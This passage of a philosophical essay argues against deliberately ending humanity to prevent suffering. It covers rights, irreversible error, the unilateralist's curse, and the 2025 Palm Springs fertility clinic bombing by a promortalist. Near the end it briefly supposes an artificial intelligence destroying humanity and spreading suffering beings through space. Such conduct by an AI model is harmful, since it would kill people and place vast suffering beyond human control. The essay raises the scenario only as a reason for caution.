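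A vote wouldn't justify removal either. If 99% of people agreed that humanity should end, 80 million would still disagree, and young children couldn't give a meaningful answer. The majority could choose not to have children themselves, but that wouldn't entitle them to decide for the rest. Even Benatar, who thinks having children is wrong, accepts that people should have a legal right to do it, just as they have a legal right to say things they ought not to say.

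These reasons would be somewhat weaker if rights had limits. Many people think it could be permissible to violate one person's rights to prevent a disaster that would kill millions. A pro-extinctionist might argue that all the future suffering on Earth is a disaster of that kind. Someone who thinks rights are absolute will reject this argument. Anyone else has to ask how sure we are that the violation would prevent the disaster, and whether a less terrible act would also prevent it. In the ordinary cases that make such exceptions tempting, people know what will happen if they do nothing, know that the act will work, and have no alternative, but none of these conditions holds for removing intelligent life.

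### Whether the suffering would end

In Smart's example the weapon is certain to work, but extinction is much harder to cause than mass death, so by far the most likely result of a real attempt would be a catastrophe with survivors. The survivors would have lost their families and perhaps their farms, hospitals and laws. They would also have reason to fear another attempt, and might accept a brutal government that promised to prevent it.

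The catastrophe might not reduce the number of future people by much. If one person in a thousand survived and the population then grew by 1% a year, it would return to eight billion after about 700 years. Recovery might be slower or never happen. If it did happen, most of the suffering the attempt was supposed to prevent would still occur, in addition to the suffering caused by the attempt.

Even complete human extinction would leave wild animals to suffer, perhaps in greater numbers. Smart suggested that his ruler might save animals as well as mankind, but a weapon that destroyed only the human race would end only the harm that humans do to animals.

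According to The Conversation, Schopenhauer thought human extinction would end animal suffering too, because he believed the natural world depends on self-conscious minds to perceive it. Hardly anyone would accept this now. Even if he were right, any self-conscious beings on other planets would keep the natural world in existence, along with its suffering.

Von Hartmann expected that if humans died out, another self-conscious species would evolve on Earth after a few aeons and all the misery would begin again. He also believed that there was life on other planets, most of it too unintelligent to do anything about its own suffering. So he concluded that giving up having children would achieve nothing lasting, and that intelligent beings had a duty to make the whole universe disappear.

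Von Hartmann never explained how this could be done. He referred vaguely to future discoveries and to humanity becoming more united and disillusioned. He hoped beings elsewhere might complete the task if humans failed, but he knew few planets could support complex life, so the duty might fall on humans alone.

Von Hartmann's reasoning counts against ending humanity any time soon. If the aim is to end all suffering everywhere, and only an enormously advanced civilization could do it, then human extinction would be a disaster by his own standards, because it would leave animals in pain and remove the only known creatures who might one day help them. He would have to want science and civilization to continue for a very long time, as most of his opponents do.

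Nobody knows whether intelligence would evolve again. The Earth should remain habitable for about another billion years, roughly 15 times as long as mammals have had since the dinosaurs died out, which leaves plenty of time for further evolution. But the steps that led to human intelligence may have been extremely improbable. Knutsson points out that a later civilization might not arise before the Earth became uninhabitable. If one did, it might treat animals better or worse than we do.

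Knutsson also lists considerations on the other side. Human extinction would prevent people from spreading suffering to other planets, and the extinction of all sentient life on Earth would make it less likely that a later civilization did so, though aliens might still settle the same planets, as Ćirković warned. Knutsson doesn't weigh these considerations against each other. He thinks it is not obvious whether killing everyone would ever be the best way to reduce suffering, even for someone who cared only about reducing suffering.

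The Conversation mainly criticizes von Hartmann for confusing removing suffering with removing those who suffer. A doctor asked to cure a patient's pain looks for its cause. People have already developed anaesthetics, vaccines and antibiotics. Pearce imagines our descendants using biotechnology to abolish pain in other animals and on other planets.

This argument against removal doesn't require confidence that Pearce is right. His hopes may never come true, and people who could abolish animal suffering might not bother. But if humans survive, someone could still reduce suffering on a large scale. Human extinction would end that possibility on Earth, perhaps permanently.

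### Mistakes that nobody could correct

Someone who concludes that humanity should end might be wrong about the facts or about ethics. Philosophers still disagree about whether happiness can make up for suffering, and whether death harms the person who dies. If humanity survives, later people can reconsider that choice, but nobody would be left to correct a mistaken decision to end it.

Even a small chance that humanity's future will be good can outweigh the harm of delaying a decision on removal. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 centuries, and each is expected to do one unit more harm than good. Delaying the decision by a century would then add one unit of net harm. But suppose there is also a 1% chance that during this century people will learn that every later century would do one unit more good than harm, either because the first estimate was wrong or because humanity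 has changed. The expected benefit of waiting is then about 1% of 10,000 units, or 100 units, which is a hundred times the harm from the delay.

The calculation assumes that later generations could still end humanity if the pessimists turned out to be right. A pessimist can object that those generations might refuse, or that by then people would have settled so many planets that nobody could stop the harm. Survival can therefore be hard to reverse too. But people haven't settled other planets yet, and those who fear it can try to prevent it or make it safer without ending humanity.

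One way to deal with uncertainty about ethics is to multiply the stakes under each theory by the chance that the theory is true, but this can't justify a confident answer about extinction until someone finds a reasonable way to compare the theories. Someone who thought there was a 90% chance that extinction would be slightly good, and a 10% chance that it would be bad by a hundred times as much, would conclude that it should be prevented. But a theory on which no happiness can ever outweigh any suffering might imply even larger stakes, and could determine the result even if almost nobody believed it. A theory that absolutely forbids killing could do the same. Because the result depends so much on how the theories are compared, nobody should kill on the basis of it.

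The danger of error also grows with the number of people who could act alone, which is Bostrom's "unilateralist's curse". Suppose 100 people each have the power to end humanity, and all of them want to do what is best. They consider the question separately, and each has a 99% chance of correctly deciding not to act. The chance that all 100 decide correctly is:

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

If 100 careful, well-meaning people could each end humanity alone, and each had an independent 1% chance of doing so by mistake, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one of them would. With 1,000 such people, the chance would be over 99.99%. If the original 100 had to decide by majority vote instead, a mistaken decision would be practically impossible, because more than half of them would have to make the same mistake.

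Individual caution isn't enough to solve this, because the outcome depends on whoever is least cautious or most mistaken. The remedy is for each person to treat the others' restraint as evidence against acting. If 99 people who share her aims have considered the same question and decided not to act, she should suspect that she is mistaken.

Widespread disagreement is weaker evidence against killing everyone if the people who disagree all share a bias. Metzinger's imaginary machine would say that humans do, because evolution has made them cling to life. But this bias can't explain all of the disagreement, since Benatar believes that people greatly overrate their lives and still rejects killing. Anyone who thought killing everyone was justified would therefore disagree with nearly everyone who thinks an empty world would be better, as well as with people who love life.

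Knutsson mentions two further reasons for restraint. People who want to reduce suffering have to live with others with different aims, and will usually achieve more by compromising. A movement that threatened everyone else's lives would also lose any chance of cooperation on factory farming or anything else.

The other reason depends on a disputed theory of rational choice, according to which your decision is evidence about what similar people decide. If the universe is large enough, many beings much like you may face similar choices but have different values. If you decided to kill everyone for the sake of your values, you would have reason to expect some of them to do things you consider terrible for the sake of theirs. Your choice is only one piece of evidence about what they do, but it could matter enormously because there could be so many of them. This argument persuades few people who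 don't already accept the theory, but the ordinary case for cooperation doesn't depend on that theory.

### The Palm Springs attack

A man acted on views of this kind on 17 May 2025, when a bomb exploded outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing the 25-year-old suspect and injuring four others. According to Michigan Public's *What we know about the Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing* (2025), all four had left medical care by late on 18 May. The explosion badly damaged the building, but the clinic had no patients that day, its staff were safe and the embryos survived.

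PBS's *FBI investigates explosion at California fertility clinic as an act of terrorism* (2025) reports that the FBI's Akil Davis said the attack had targeted the clinic and the bureau was treating it as an intentional act of terrorism. The suspect reportedly called himself a promortalist, someone who thinks it is right to end suffering by ending lives, and followed efilism, a fringe online view that sentient life itself is the problem.

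The FBI described the attacker's ideas as nihilistic and said it was examining evidence of antinatalist views. Benatar objects to using either label to explain the attack. Nihilists think nothing matters, but Benatar writes that the attacker had values, many of them wrong. He also points out that antinatalists think it matters a great deal not to inflict harm. He thinks journalists should have paid more attention to promortalism, which has a much clearer connection with killing. Benatar condemned the use of his own ideas to justify violence, which he has repeatedly opposed.

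The attacker had also recommended videos by a well-known efilist. The day after the bombing, the efilist denounced it in a video, according to The Intercept's *What is “Efilism,” the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the Palm Springs Bomber?* (2025). But GNET (2025), a research network that studies online extremism, found that several prominent figures in the efilist community had justified violence, played down its effects or even called for it. Efilism's main Reddit forum had rules against violent speech, though GNET suspects that the moderators were partly trying to keep Reddit from closing the forum.

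Benatar is right that a belief about having children doesn't imply that anyone may attack people who want them. He compares his position to Christianity, which Christians don't have to give up just because some of them have killed abortion providers. The comparison is a fair defence of discussing the idea, but it is less reassuring about the communities that form around it, because someone who is already angry may accept the claim that life is a harm and ignore the argument against killing. Writers who defend the claim therefore have good reason to give the argument against killing equal prominence.

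The attack did not reduce the suffering the attacker objected to. It injured four people, frightened patients and staff at other clinics, and associated a peaceful view with terrorism.

### If humanity will soon end anyway

If technology will soon end humanity anyway, removing it now would prevent less harm. At a constant annual extinction risk of 1%, removal would prevent, on average, 100 years of whatever harm people do. At 0.1% it would prevent 1,000 years, and at 0.001% it would prevent 100,000. If the forecast is 1% but the true risk is 0.001%, the case for removal, judged only by the harm prevented, is a thousand times stronger than the forecast implies.

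The same is true if the danger is temporary. In the earlier example, where the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century afterwards, more than 99% of the expected future harm falls in the safer period. But people would probably have reached that period by learning to control dangerous technology and settle their conflicts, so they might not treat animals, or each other, exactly as they do now.

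Even if a catastrophe would eventually kill everybody, removing humanity earlier would kill people who would otherwise have escaped it. If the catastrophe were a century away, nearly everyone alive today would die of other causes before it happened. Killing them now would take away the rest of their lives and the lives of the people who would have come after them. A defender of removal would overlook these losses by replying that an earlier catastrophe wouldn't add any deaths. Humanity's short life expectancy wouldn't justify killing people, just as a doctor may not kill a patient merely because the patient has only a year left.

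The forecast gives some support to ending humanity peacefully. If everyone freely stopped having children, there might be nobody left for a later catastrophe to kill. But it would take about 120 years for the last people to die, and if the annual risk stayed at 1%, there would be a 70% chance of catastrophe before then. The risk might fall as the population shrank, though a society of old people might also be less able to cope with an accident. Preventing the catastrophe would also spare people those violent deaths, without ending humanity.

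Removal would prevent more harm if the forecast catastrophe led to even greater suffering. Knutsson notes that an artificial intelligence that destroyed humanity might spread through space and create far more beings who could suffer. Stopping that process early could prevent an enormous amount of harm. But this is a reason not to build such a machine, or to wait until people know how to make it safe. It also means that a pro-extinctionist who wants less suffering can't welcome every extinction that technology might cause.

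Someone who accepts the forecast of human extinction and argues for removal has to show that an earlier end would be better than both the expected one and trying to prevent it. The damage people would do in the remaining years does not show this by itself, because reforms could reduce that damage while leaving people alive.
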